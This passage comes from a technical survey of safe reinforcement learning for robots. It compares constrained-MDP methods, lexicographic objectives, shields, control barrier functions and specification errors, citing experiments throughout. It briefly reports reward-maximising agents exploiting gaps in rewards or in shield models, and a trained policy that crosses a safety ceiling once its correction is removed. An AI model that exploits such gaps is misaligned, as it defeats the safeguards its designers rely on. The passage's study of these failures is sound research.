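| PPOSauté | Adds the remaining cost budget to the state | 25% | 1 |
| P3O | Raises a penalty after violations | 71% | 8 |
| FOCOPS | Limits expected cost in each update | 83% | 6 |
| CRPO | Alternates between reward and cost | 58% | 3 |

The Lagrangian method PPOLag met the limit most reliably but rarely earned the highest reward. Subtracting the cost from the reward, as a fixed penalty does, met the limit only half the time. Safety didn't always reduce performance much. In one episode of a navigation task, a CRPO robot steered around most hazards and reached 31 goals, while the PPO robot drove straight through them and reached 33.

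The ranking by reward is sensitive to training settings and to chance. On a task where the robot pushes a block, changing one general training setting raised the reward of PPOLag, PPOPID and P3O from between 25 and 34 to about 81, which put them ahead of FOCOPS. With two training runs per method, the 95 percent interval around the average score was about plus or minus 90 percent of the average, and with five runs it was about plus or minus 22 percent. Tomilin and colleagues used ten runs for their main comparison.

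Learning from camera images was even harder. On five of the eight tasks, none of the four methods tested with images learned a meaningful policy, not even PPO, which had no limit to meet.

### The dispute over the reward hypothesis

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, a central idea in reinforcement learning, holds that every goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected total of one reward signal. A constrained problem that can't be turned into an ordinary one with a single reward would be evidence against this hypothesis.

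Its supporters can cite a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. If someone's preferences between gambles satisfy four conditions of rationality, each outcome can be given a number such that the person always prefers the gamble with the highest expected value. Supporters can also argue that people accept trade-offs even where they speak of absolute rules. An owner who lets a robot move at all accepts some risk of an accident, so the owner must be trading accidents against deliveries at some rate, even without having worked it out.

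Szepesvári concludes that the reward hypothesis is too narrow for problems with limits on expected cost. Single-reward methods are still useful for these problems because Lagrangian training relies on them, and Szepesvári recommends understanding the simpler single-reward problem first.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, set out exactly when the hypothesis holds. They describe a goal as a set of preferences between gambles over finite histories. A reward that depends only on the latest observation and action can represent the goal if and only if the preferences satisfy five conditions:

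- Completeness: for any two gambles, one is better or they are equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: mixing A and B with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the strength of preference between them by a factor between 0 and 1, which depends only on that step.

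The first four axioms are von Neumann and Morgenstern's. The fifth removes the need for memory. This axiom fails for Abel and colleagues' task of choosing a different action in each of two states, because the value of the second action depends on the first.

Constrained MDPs violate the independence axiom. This warehouse example adapts one from Bowling and colleagues. The owner allows an average of 0.5 entries per shift. A fast shift brings 100 deliveries and one entry, and a slow shift brings 70 deliveries and no entries. Plan A chooses between them by coin toss, so it averages 85 deliveries and 0.5 entries. The owner must prefer it to Plan B, which always runs fast shifts and so breaks the limit.

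Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a supervisor will order a slow shift whatever the plan. A then averages 77.5 deliveries and 0.25 entries, while B averages 85 deliveries and 0.5 entries. Both meet the limit and B delivers more, so the owner must now prefer B. The safe shifts ordered by the supervisor lower the average number of entries, which allows more violations in the other shifts. That is reasonable for a fuel budget but hard to justify for an aisle where people work, so this failure counts against the cost limit at least as much as against the hypothesis.

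Constrained MDPs also break continuity. Plan A uses the whole allowance, so replacing it with an always-fast shift even one time in a million breaks the limit. (In their own example of this, Bowling and colleagues describe a permitted outcome as forbidden, but another outcome in the same example makes the argument work.)

### Only weighted sums

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, asked when one reward can replace several. They required the new reward to rank all policies in the same order as the original objective. They proved that this is possible only if the objective is equivalent to a weighted sum,

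w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + wₖRₖ,

with fixed weights. Apart from trivial cases, such as rewards that already agree about every pair of policies, neither a cost limit nor strict priority has this form.

The theorem depends on ranking every policy. Any single deterministic policy that uses only the current state is optimal under some reward. Shah and colleagues' penalty threshold is compatible with the theorem because a large enough weight only has to rank the right policy first.

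Skalse and Abate defend the stricter test because a learning algorithm in robotics seldom finds the best policy, so the reward also has to rank imperfect policies correctly. With a penalty of 400 per entry, for example, the warehouse robot earns most on the clear route, as the owner wants. But if a half-trained robot takes 20 steps per delivery on that route, it earns 0.05 per step, compared with about 0.086 for the edge route. The combined reward therefore favours switching from a slow, safe policy to an unsafe one, whereas strict priority ranks the slow policy higher.

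### Strict priority without continuity

Suppose 100 deliveries without an entry are better than 70, and any entry is worse than both. Continuity requires some gamble between 100 safe deliveries and an entry to be exactly as good as 70 safe deliveries. Under strict priority no such gamble exists, because the gamble is better than 70 safe deliveries if there is no chance of an entry and worse if there is any chance, even one in a billion.

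Melvin Hausner showed in 1954 that if the continuity axiom is dropped from the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, each outcome has a list of numbers instead of one, and the first number that differs decides every comparison. His theorem doesn't give the length of the list. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman proved in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) that two numbers are enough if there is a single "infinitely bad" outcome and continuity holds among the safe ones. The first number is the probability of safety minus 1, and the second is an ordinary expected utility.

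They also extended the theory to decisions over time, in what they call lexicographic MDPs. Let u₁ and u₂ be the two numbers for the rest of a run. A safe step with reward r, after which the run continues, changes them to

first number: u₁
second number: (1 + u₁) · r + γu₂.

Since 1 + u₁ is the probability that the rest of the run is safe, a reward of 1 counts as 0.9 if there is a 10 percent chance of disaster later. Rewards collected earlier in a run that ends in disaster therefore count for nothing. The disaster also ends the run, so the robot can't exploit having already failed.

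Shakerinava and colleagues attribute the better behaviour of lexicographic MDPs to independence, which strict priority satisfies and cost limits don't. In a lexicographic MDP with finitely many states and actions, some deterministic, memoryless policy is optimal from every starting state. Their proof assumes that every number in the list is discounted. Their own two-number version uses an undiscounted probability of safety, so the theorem doesn't directly cover a requirement to stay safe forever.

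Strict priority also doesn't require the designer to set a cost limit. If some policy has zero risk, strict priority gives the same policy as setting the cost limit to zero. If every policy carries some risk, no policy can meet that limit, but strict priority still selects one with the lowest risk.

### Learning with two sets of values

*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) adapts standard algorithms to rewards ranked in strict priority. One of these algorithms is Q-learning, which estimates the long-term value of every action in every state. The adapted version keeps a separate estimate for each reward. To choose an action, it first rules out any whose value for the first reward is more than a tolerance τ below the best, then picks the remaining action with the highest value for the second. It applies the same restriction when it updates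 its estimates.

Suppose the robot starts a shift with the following estimates, and the true chance of no entry on the clear route is 1.

| Action | Chance of no entry | Deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| Park | 1.000 | 0 |
| Clear route | 0.998 | 70 |
| Edge route | 0.905 | 100 |

With τ = 0, a small estimation error makes the robot park. With τ = 0.01, parking and the clear route count as tied, and the robot takes the clear route. With τ = 0.1, the edge route counts as tied too, and the robot takes it.

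The algorithm converges to the right policy if the robot tries every action in every state infinitely often and the tolerance τ is positive but smaller than the true differences between action values. The designer usually doesn't know those differences. For larger tolerances, Skalse and colleagues prove that the loss in the first objective is eventually at most τ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and τ = 0.01, this bound is 1, which is no guarantee if the objective is a probability, because a probability can't fall by more than 1. With τ = 0.0001, the bound is 0.01.

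A second algorithm, for neural-network policies, improves the first reward, then improves the second while keeping the first near the level it has reached. It enforces this constraint with Lagrange multipliers, but the designer does not have to set the level. Neither algorithm keeps the robot safe while it learns. The first reward must also represent the formula correctly, which is difficult for the same reasons as with any translated reward.

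### Putting the formula itself first

*Omega-Regular Reward Machines* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2023) combines a Büchi automaton with a reward machine. The robot's first objective is to maximise the probability of visiting accepting states infinitely often, and its second is to maximise its discounted reward. The method covers every LTL formula. "Omega-regular" refers to the slightly larger class of requirements that Büchi automata can express.

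In their example, a robot patrols the four corner rooms of an office, but a dangling electrical wire blocks the way between two of them. The robot can go the long way round or try to fix the wire, with a 1 in 5 chance of being disabled. Suppose the repair would shorten each round from 30 steps to 20, and the robot receives a reward of 1 per round with γ = 0.99. The expected return is then about 2.8 for the long way and about 3.6 for the repair, so a robot trained with an ordinary reward machine should attempt the repair. If "patrol forever" is the first priority, the robot should take the long way, because it succeeds with probability 1 instead of 0.8. A robot trained by this method learned to avoid the wire.

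The reward is still useful. If people want both their mail and their coffee, the formula can require both deliveries while the reward favours bringing the mail first so that the coffee stays hot. Hahn and colleagues also suggest using the method for the CoastRunners boat, which would have to finish the race before its points counted.

Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2026), in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, put the formula ahead of a long-run average reward. Their reward machine has an extra switch that works as follows:

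1. While the switch is off, the robot receives its ordinary reward.
2. At each step the switch turns on with a small probability β.
3. While it is on, the machine deducts so much from each reward that the result is always worse than any ordinary reward.
4. The switch turns off when the automaton makes an accepting transition.

With β = 0.001, the robot can collect ordinary rewards for about 1,000 steps on average before it has to make progress on the formula. It can also reset the automaton or the switch, but this incurs a large penalty. If β is small enough and the penalties are large enough, the best policy maximises the satisfaction probability, and its average reward is within any chosen margin of the best possible. The right values of β and the penalties depend on the environment.

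The robot can learn in one continuous run, without being reset. But the basic method requires every state to be reachable from every other, and it covers only formulas that the robot can still satisfy whatever it has done so far. This includes GF charger (visit the charger infinitely often) but not G ¬zone (never enter the zone), since a single entry violates it permanently.

### What strict priority costs

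A margin is necessary because there may be no best finite-memory policy. Kazemi and colleagues describe a robot that earns 1 per step in one place and must visit another infinitely often. If it spends k steps earning between visits, its average reward is k/(k + 2), which is 0.98 for k = 98 and always increases with k. The robot can satisfy the formula with probability 1 and still earn a long-run average of 1 if it makes each gap between visits longer than the last. The warehouse robot would likewise recharge less and less often under GF charger, which sets no deadline.

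Strict priority has the opposite problem when the formula does distinguish between policies, because any gain in satisfaction probability, however small, then outweighs any amount of reward. Suppose the robot has a one in 10 million chance per trip of slipping into the zone even from the clear route. Over 70 trips, this lowers the satisfaction probability by 0.000007. A parked robot has no such risk, so under strict priority the robot parks and gives up all 70 deliveries.

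On a real floor, two policies hardly ever have exactly the same risk, so the reward might never affect which policy is chosen. But if the run is endless and even a parked robot has a tiny chance per step of ending up in the zone, every policy has probability 0 of satisfying the requirement. The policies then all tie, the choice depends only on the reward, and the robot drives through the zone. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that strict priority suits only objectives that nobody would trade off, and that such cases may be uncommon.

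Some algorithms allow a slack, so policies whose satisfaction probability is slightly below the best still qualify. A slack of 0.01 makes the clear route acceptable again. The robot then uses up the slack by making ten trips along the edge route, as it did under a minimum satisfaction probability of 0.99.

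## Can the requirement be enforced outside the reward, while the robot acts?

A designer can also leave the delivery reward unchanged and add software that checks each action before the robot carries it out. The software blocks every action that would break the requirement or make a later violation unavoidable, and the robot uses the reward only to choose among the remaining actions. The warehouse owner needs no penalty, weight or cost limit, and the check protects people in the aisle starting with the first training run, when the policy is still poor. But the software has to predict where each action leads, so the designer must know more about the robot and its surroundings than reinforcement learning usually requires.

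### Permissive strategies

Wen, Ehlers and Topcu (2015), in *Correct-by-synthesis reinforcement learning with temporal logic constraints*, split the problem into two stages. The first stage ignores the reward and treats the robot's surroundings as an opponent that can make any move the model allows. It computes a permissive strategy, which lists the allowed actions in each situation instead of picking one. The second stage deletes all other actions from the model and runs a learning algorithm on the reduced model. Every policy in the reduced model satisfies the temporal logic formula, so the algorithm can explore without violating it.

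A safety requirement always has a maximally permissive strategy, which allows every behaviour that is certain to meet the requirement. A robot restricted to this strategy loses only the reward that the requirement itself rules out. Wen and colleagues tested this with two robots that took turns moving on a 4 × 4 grid. The learning robot had to avoid colliding with the other one and received a reward of 1 whenever the two stood diagonally from each other. With γ = 0.9, a robot that needs k moves to reach a diagonal position can earn at most 0.9ᵏ/(1 − 0.9), which is 10, 9, 8.1 or 7.29 for k from 0 to 3. The learned policy's returns converged to these values, so the policy was optimal.

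The designer has to list the moves available to both sides, but doesn't need to know any probabilities or the reward. Computation time grows quickly with the size of the floor. Extracting the strategy took about 0.2 seconds for the 4 × 4 grid and 300 seconds for a 10 × 10 grid.

### Shields

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, moved the check into a separate component, the shield, which can run alongside any learning algorithm. The designer supplies a safety requirement and a coarse model of the surroundings, which lists what can happen after each action but contains no probabilities. Software then builds the shield in three steps:

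1. Translate the requirement into an automaton and combine it with the coarse model.
2. Find every combined state from which the robot can avoid a violation forever, whatever the surroundings do.
3. Permit an action only if all its possible outcomes are among those states.

The second step makes the shield act early enough. In an example from Alshiekh and colleagues, a 100-litre hot-water tank must never overflow or run dry. Up to 2 litres per second flow in while the valve is open, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because 6 more litres could flow in before the valve can close again. Similarly, a shield for a fast warehouse robot would have to make the robot brake well before the forbidden zone.

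The shield can come before the policy and give it a list of permitted actions, or come after the policy and replace any chosen action that isn't permitted. The second arrangement also works for a policy that is already trained, without retraining it.

The shield's coarse model must include everything that can happen. If it omits the slip on the edge route, the shield permits that route, and the robot takes it because the delivery reward favours it as faster than the clear route. A reward-maximising robot can exploit an omission in the shield's model, much as it exploits a gap in a reward. If the model includes the slip, the shield blocks the edge route whether the slip happens once in a thousand trips or once in a billion.

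### Shields that accept some risk

If the robot could slip into the zone from anywhere, even while parked, no action would be completely safe and such a shield couldn't exist. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, therefore compare risks. For each action, their software calculates the probability of an eventual violation if the robot takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. The shield permits the action if

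δ · (risk of this action) ≤ risk of the safest action,

where δ is a setting between 0 and 1. At δ = 1, only the safest actions remain, and at δ = 0, the shield blocks nothing. At δ = 0.1, the robot may take up to ten times the lowest possible risk. If the lowest risk is zero, any δ above zero blocks every risky action, so a robot with a perfectly safe clear route still can't use the edge route.

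This shield needs probabilities for how the other moving agents behave, which Jansen and colleagues estimated from observations. They then built a model that left out everything relevant only to the reward, which made it at least ten orders of magnitude smaller. They tested the shield on the arcade game Pac-Man and on simulated service robots in a warehouse. In both tests, shielded learners had fewer violations, performed better and needed far fewer training episodes than unshielded ones.

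However, the shield checks one decision at a time, so small risks can add up. Suppose the warehouse robot must end each shift with a parking manoeuvre that has a 0.001 chance of taking it into the zone. Before every trip, the safest plan has a risk of 0.001, and a plan with one edge trip has a risk of about 0.002. A shield with δ = 0.5 therefore permits an edge trip every time. Over 100 edge trips and the parking manoeuvre, the total risk is almost 0.1.

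*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) points out that the earlier method has no formal guarantee, and adds a risk budget to the robot's state. With each action, the policy also sets a budget for each possible next state. The average of these budgets can't exceed the current budget, and none can be lower than the unavoidable risk in its state. With a budget of 0.01 and a slip probability of 0.001, the robot can make ten trips on the edge route and must then keep to the clear route.

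A minimum satisfaction probability of 0.99 led to the same behaviour, but only once the robot had learned the best policy. The risk budget limits every policy the robot tries, including the untrained one. The limit applies to each run separately, so in 1,000 training runs the robot could still enter the zone about ten times.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues assume that the designer knows the transition probabilities that matter for safety. Several newer methods learn them or do without them:

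- *ProSh* (2025) uses a learned estimate of risk instead of a model. Its guarantee depends on the accuracy of that estimate, and its theory mainly covers environments without randomness.
- *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates the transition probabilities during training and updates the shield and the policy together.
- Probabilistic logic shields, which *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) describes, multiply the policy's probability for each action by the estimated probability that the action is safe. They usually judge only the next low-level action, so they can miss a danger several steps ahead.

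A learned estimate tends to be least accurate early in training, when the policy is also at its worst. *ProSh* suggests a safety margin that adapts to the estimate's accuracy, but leaves this for future work.

### Why "eventually" needs a deadline

Under the requirement GF charger, neither a shield nor a penalty has a particular step at which to act. As long as the robot can still reach the charger, it can make one more delivery and still meet the requirement, so a shield that blocks only irreversible mistakes would always permit one more delivery.

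The reward encourages such delays. In an example from Wen and colleagues, as in the one from Kazemi and colleagues, the robot can always earn more by putting off the required visit a little longer.

If the requirement has a deadline, as in G F≤90 charger, a shield can count the steps since the last visit and compare the steps left with the number needed to reach the charger. When the two are equal, it permits only the shortest path there. Wen and colleagues tested such counters on a 3 × 3 version of their grid, where the learning robot also had to keep visiting either of two corner cells. A robot that earned 1 at every step would have a return of 10.

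| Maximum counter value | Highest return | Learning time |
|---|---|---|
| No counter | 5.74 | 10 seconds |
| 4 | 8.09 | 10 seconds |
| 8 | 9.24 | 27 seconds |
| 14 | 9.70 | 84 seconds |
| 20 | 9.86 | 276 seconds |

Without a counter, the strategy kept no record of the last visit, so it had to rule out every detour the robot could repeat forever. A looser deadline allowed a higher return but enlarged the model and slowed learning.

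*Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) describes a shield that enforces liveness requirements without a deadline chosen in advance. It works with policies that choose actions at random, and gradually makes progress towards the requirement more likely. Suppose a policy turns towards the charger at a certain junction with probability 0.01 and otherwise continues delivering. Each time the robot passes without turning, the shield adds 0.01 to the weight of turning and rescales the two weights so that they sum to 1. This reduces the number of passes needed for a roughly 50% chance of turning from 69 to 12.

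The shield also deletes any action whose probability falls to a set threshold. With a threshold of 0.005, after 19,700 passes it deletes the option to continue delivering. So this method has a deadline too, although the designer sets it indirectly and the robot hardly ever reaches it.

Anand and colleagues prove that if the robot can meet the requirement from every state, small enough settings keep the discounted return as close as desired to that of the original policy. Small settings preserve the reward by allowing long gaps between visits, which may not suit a real battery. The shield requires the set of possible transitions, but not their probabilities.

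### Control barrier functions

A robot's motors take continuous commands, such as a speed or a force, instead of choosing from a short list of actions. Control barrier functions provide a similar check for these commands. The designer defines a function h of the robot's state that is positive inside the safe region, zero on its boundary and negative outside. Every command must then satisfy

rate of change of h ≥ −α · h,

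where α is a positive constant. The robot can approach the boundary, but it has to slow down as it gets closer.

Suppose h is the distance to the forbidden zone, the robot's velocity follows its commands immediately, and α is 1 per second. The robot may then approach the zone at up to 0.5 metres per second from 0.5 metres away, and at up to 0.1 metres per second from 0.1 metres away. At each time step, software finds the command that satisfies the inequality and is closest to the policy's output. If the policy outputs 1 metre per second straight towards the zone from 0.5 metres away, the software reduces the speed to 0.5 metres per second. It leaves a command to drive parallel to the boundary unchanged.

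The software needs the robot's equations of motion to calculate how a command changes h. If the robot has momentum, h must depend on speed as well as distance. For example, a cart that travels at 2 metres per second and can brake at 1 metre per second squared needs 2 metres to stop. For a robot with many moving parts, the hardest task is often finding an h that always leaves at least one permitted command within the motors' limits.

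### Recharging on time during training

Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray (2026), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints*, build barrier functions from STL deadlines. For a single visit to a charger, the function measures the robot's spare time:

b = steps left − (worst-case distance to the charger) / (robot's top speed − strongest disturbance).

The charger can move, so the worst-case distance includes the farthest it could travel in the time left. Suppose the robot has 40 steps left and the charger is 20 metres away, moving at up to 0.2 metres per step. The robot moves at 1 metre per step, but disturbances can slow it by up to 0.1. The worst-case distance is 20 + 0.2 × 40 = 28 metres, which takes about 31 steps at 0.9 metres per step, so b, the spare time, is about 9 steps. As b approaches zero, the correction steers the robot towards the charger. If there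 are several tasks, the software finds a feasible order for them and uses the barrier function with the least spare time.

In the first of two simulations, a robot earned reward for reaching a goal area and monitoring it. In each 300-step episode, it also had to visit one of two moving chargers within every 90-step window. It met this requirement in 99.56 percent of training episodes.

The second simulation had a harder requirement. The robot had to reach one randomly moving target within the first 60 steps and another between steps 150 and 180, stay at each for 10 steps, and visit a moving charger at least once every 110 steps. It satisfied the whole requirement in 95.2 percent of training episodes.

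Both robots earned less reward than one trained without a requirement, and the robot with the harder requirement earned the least. Some loss is unavoidable, because the robot has to leave the goal area to recharge. Yüksel and colleagues didn't compare their robots with the best policy that meets the requirement, so the experiments don't show how much of the loss was avoidable. Some of it may have been, because the barrier function is designed for the possibility that the charger always moves away at top speed, which can make the robot leave earlier than it needs to.

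Most of the failures were late arrivals. Sometimes the robot can't move fast enough to satisfy the inequality, and without some relaxation the software would find no valid command. It therefore adds a slack variable ε, which it keeps as small as possible, and requires only that

rate of change of b ≥ −α · b − ε.

When b falls to −ε/α, the right-hand side is zero, so b can't fall further. Since b measures time, a robot that starts with spare time is at most ε/α steps late. For example, with α = 0.5 and a slack of at most 1, it is at most two steps late.

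The designer doesn't know how much slack the robot will need, so the theorem doesn't give a maximum delay in advance. The formula is still false if the robot recharges after 92 steps instead of 90. A battery with some reserve can tolerate this, but the same relaxation applied to G ¬zone would let the robot enter the zone.

Unlike the learning algorithm, the correction needs a model of the robot. It assumes that the robot can move in any direction immediately, and that the designer knows the robot's top speed, the strongest disturbance and the charger's top speed. A wheeled robot that has to turn first would need a more cautious formula, which Yüksel and colleagues mention but don't test.

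### Following a path that leaves the safe region

*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) compared several kinds of enforcement with penalties and constrained learning on two tasks where the reward and the requirement conflict by design. In the first, a simulated vehicle earned reward for following a path that swung 2.5 metres to either side, but had to stay within 1.8 metres of the lane's centre. In the second, a simulated quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) earned reward for flying a vertical loop that reached 3.5 metres, but had to stay below 3 metres.

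Their own method, PS2-RL, doesn't require the designer to find a barrier function for the whole safe region. It starts from a small region where a simple controller provably keeps the robot safe, such as a hovering position for the quadrotor, and then works as follows:

1. Train a backup policy to reach that region quickly without leaving the safe area.
2. At each step, simulate the backup policy from the robot's current state to check that it would arrive safely within one or two seconds.
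3. Change the task policy's command as little as possible so that this escape remains available.
4. Train the task policy with the correction switched on.

The backup policy doesn't need its own safety proof, because the simulation checks whether it works from each state. A poor backup policy restricts the robot more but doesn't make it unsafe. The designer must still know the equations of motion.

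Yun and colleagues trained two policies with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard learning algorithm, using a penalty of 1 per unsafe step for one and 1,000 for the other. They also tested CPO and SAC with a Lagrange multiplier, both with a cost limit of zero. CBF-RL used a conventional barrier function, and model predictive shielding (MPS) switched to a recovery policy whenever the task policy's action would make recovery impossible.

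They trained each method ten times and tested each resulting policy in 1,000 episodes. In the table, "error" is the typical distance from the reference path, measured sideways for the vehicle.

| Method | Lane: safe episodes | Lane: error | Loop: safe episodes | Loop: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, penalty 1 | 1.8% | 0.53 m | 47.3% | 1.00 m |
| SAC, penalty 1,000 | 100% | 1.11 m | 99.9% | 1.14 m |
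| SAC, Lagrangian | 30.0% | 0.52 m | 58.6% | 1.94 m |
| CPO | 64.2% | 2.51 m | 70.0% | 10.62 m |
| CBF-RL | 100% | 1.75 m | 100% | 3.71 m |
| MPS | 97.8% | 0.68 m | 100% | 1.99 m |
| PS2-RL, hand-designed backup | 100% | 0.97 m | 100% | 1.34 m |
| PS2-RL, learned backup | 100% | 0.53 m | 100% | 0.59 m |

No safe vehicle could follow the path exactly. Following it perfectly up to the lane limit and then driving along the limit would still give an error of about 0.35 metres over each full swing. PS2-RL's error of 0.53 metres is fairly close. The policy with a penalty of 1 had the same error as PS2-RL but left the lane in almost every episode.

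With the large penalty, every vehicle stayed in the lane and the quadrotor never exceeded its ceiling by more than 4 millimetres. But errors were about twice as large as with PS2-RL, and the penalty came with no guarantee. Yun and colleagues tested only two penalties, so a value between 1 and 1,000 might have given a better balance, though finding it would have taken trial and error.

CBF-RL was completely safe on both tasks but followed the path less closely than the policy with the large penalty. On the quadrotor, its barrier function could correct only the thrust, not the rotation the drone needs for a tight loop. Enforcement can therefore greatly reduce the reward if the barrier function forbids too much. In PS2-RL, replacing a hand-designed backup policy with a learned one roughly halved the error on both tasks. Near the ceiling, the learned backup could recover from 69 percent of the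 tested states, compared with 36 percent for the hand-designed one.

These tests took place in simulation with known equations of motion. A real quadrotor would also face wind and sensor errors, and its behaviour wouldn't quite match the model.

### Has the policy learned the requirement?

Yun and colleagues took the PS2-RL quadrotor policy with the smallest tracking error and switched off the correction after training. The drone then crossed the ceiling in all 1,000 test episodes, by an average of 0.49 metres at its highest point. With the correction on, it never crossed the ceiling. The trained policy therefore still depended on the correction to stay below the ceiling.

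Training gave it little reason to do so, because the robot earns reward for the command it carries out, and a command that aims through the ceiling therefore earns the same as the corrected version. Alshiekh and colleagues had described this problem in 2017. If the learning algorithm credits an unsafe action with the reward of its replacement, unsafe actions can become part of the best policy. Penalising the unsafe action instead doesn't guarantee that the final policy avoids it, so they concluded that the shield must stay on after training in either case.

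In a second test, Yun and colleagues took a policy trained only to follow the loop and then added the correction. This drone was also safe in every episode, so the safety came entirely from the correction. But its errors in position, speed and orientation were 69 to 82 percent larger than those of the policy trained with the correction. The paper reports this as "41–45% worse tracking", but those figures measure how much training with the correction reduces the errors. Training with the correction therefore improved performance within the safe region but didn't make the policy safe on its own.

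Both tests used a single trained policy, but its failure in every episode without the correction is hard to attribute to chance. A high success rate with a shield on is therefore little evidence of how the policy would behave without it. Yüksel and colleagues didn't test their robot without the correction. Their policy, as they define it, depends on the robot's state but not on the time left, so on its own it would have no direct information about when a recharge was due.

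CBF-RL penalises the policy during training for commands that need correcting. Yun and colleagues kept the correction on during testing, so their results don't show whether the penalty taught the policy to stay safe without it.

### Robot foundation models

A robot foundation model is a large neural network, pretrained on varied data, that turns camera images and an instruction such as "find a laptop" into actions. Retraining one for every new requirement would be expensive. *Specification-Aware Distribution Shaping for Robotics Foundation Models* instead enforces STL requirements by changing the probabilities the model assigns to its next actions.

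The method needs a second policy designed only to satisfy the formula. For each possible action, it simulates the robot taking that action and then following the second policy. If the simulated run breaks the formula, the method sets the action's probability to zero, then rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. For example, if the model gives "forward" a probability of 0.6, "left" 0.3 and "right" 0.1, and "forward" fails the check, "left" rises to 0.75 and "right" to 0.25. This is the smallest change to the probabilities, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, that removes every failing action.

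The method can handle deadlines because it looks ahead to the end of the run. An earlier method, SafeDec, predicted only the next state, which is enough to keep a robot out of a room but not to make it reach a charger within 60 steps.

The robot is guaranteed to satisfy the formula if the second policy can do so from the starting position and the robot moves exactly as the simulation predicts. If the robot drifts off course and no action passes the check, the second policy takes over, but the guarantee no longer applies. The designer also needs a floor plan showing the walls, large furniture and every region named in the formula.

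The researchers tested three foundation models on a simulated household robot. Each model had to find a laptop, and the STL formula required the robot to visit three regions within 180 steps and stay out of two others. They used two versions of the second policy, one trained with Meng and colleagues' TGPO method and the other with a method that rewards the robot for staying inside a narrowing "funnel". The table gives the share of 200 runs in which the robot found the laptop.

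| Foundation model | Unmodified | With funnel policy | With TGPO policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPOC | 81.5% | 71.5% | 59.0% |
| PoliFormer | 100% | 97.5% | 85.0% |
| FLaRe | 100% | 99.0% | 95.5% |

The robot satisfied the formula in every run with the method. It never did so without the method, which is unsurprising because the unmodified models had no information about the formula. Enforcement also interfered with the search for the laptop, which is the more informative result. It lowered the success rate by between 1 percentage point (FLaRe with the funnel policy) and 22.5 points (SPOC with the TGPO policy).

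The choice of second policy affected how well the robot did its main task, as the choice of backup policy did in PS2-RL. The TGPO policy may have been able to recover from fewer situations, so the method would have had to block more actions. SPOC's performance on the main task fell the most with either policy. SPOC had learned only by imitating shortest paths, and the detours to the three regions probably took it to places its demonstrations didn't cover, where policies trained by imitation often perform poorly.

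## What if the requirement is the part that is wrong?

A shield enforces the formula that the designer wrote, even if the owner wanted something else. Suppose the warehouse owner bans the robot from an aisle because people work there, but nobody works there at night. G ¬zone still keeps the robot out, so it makes 100 deliveries in 1,000 steps instead of 167. The owner would have been happy with the faster route at night, because the requirement they had in mind was

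G(people ⇒ ¬zone),

which closes the aisle only while people are in it.

People can make mistakes in formulas as well as in rewards, which is a reason to sometimes follow the reward instead of the formula. But the delivery reward contains no information about whether the aisle is empty, so a robot that followed it would also use the aisle during the day. A conflict between the two is therefore a reason for a person to check the formula, but it doesn't justify letting the robot ignore it.

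### How often people get formulas wrong

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) began the study in *Little Tricky Logic* after a speaker made a mistake while introducing LTL in a talk on robot planning and nobody noticed. They first collected likely misunderstandings from 90 students, then asked three more groups to translate short English sentences into LTL and LTL formulas into English. The table gives the share of wrong answers.

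| Group | English to LTL | LTL to English |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 47% | 23% |
| 29 researchers who had used LTL | 28% | 15% |
| 11 students, thinking aloud | 47% | 24% |

The most common error in writing formulas was to leave out an "always" (G). Suppose the robot must stay parked for good after an alarm, which is written G(alarm ⇒ G parked). Without the second G, the robot has to be parked only while the alarm is sounding. In their study, Greenman and colleagues mistakenly call one wrong answer, (G red) U ¬red, impossible to satisfy. By the usual definition of "until", it is true whenever the red light is off at the first step.

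The researchers chose questions that had already revealed misunderstandings, so the error rates may be higher than for typical formulas of the same length. But real specifications are often much longer.

Checking a finished specification is also difficult. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) showed 62 people maps of a capture-the-flag game, each with an STL specification for the blue team. Participants had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win, some would lose, or no plan could meet it. They judged 30 cases each, and their average score was 45 percent, with a standard deviation of 20 points, compared with about 33 percent for random guessing.

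Participants tended to approve specifications, and when a specification allowed the blue team to lose, they were wrong more often than right. Rewriting the formulas as indented English text or as decision trees made no significant difference. People who knew formal methods scored somewhat higher, but they were as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. The game was new to everyone and mistakes had no serious consequences, so the figures don't directly predict how well engineers check real robots.

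### Formulas written by language models

Software can also translate an instruction into a formula. In *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026) tested this on three sets of instructions and counted a translation as correct only if it was logically equivalent to the reference formula.

| Translator | Places not known in advance | New formula structures | Mine rover commands |
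|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.0% | 74.0% | 97.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.5% | 73.3% | 96.2% |
| Schön and colleagues' translator | 80.0% | 66.3% | 95.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, fine-tuned | 80.1% | 52.2% | 83.6% |

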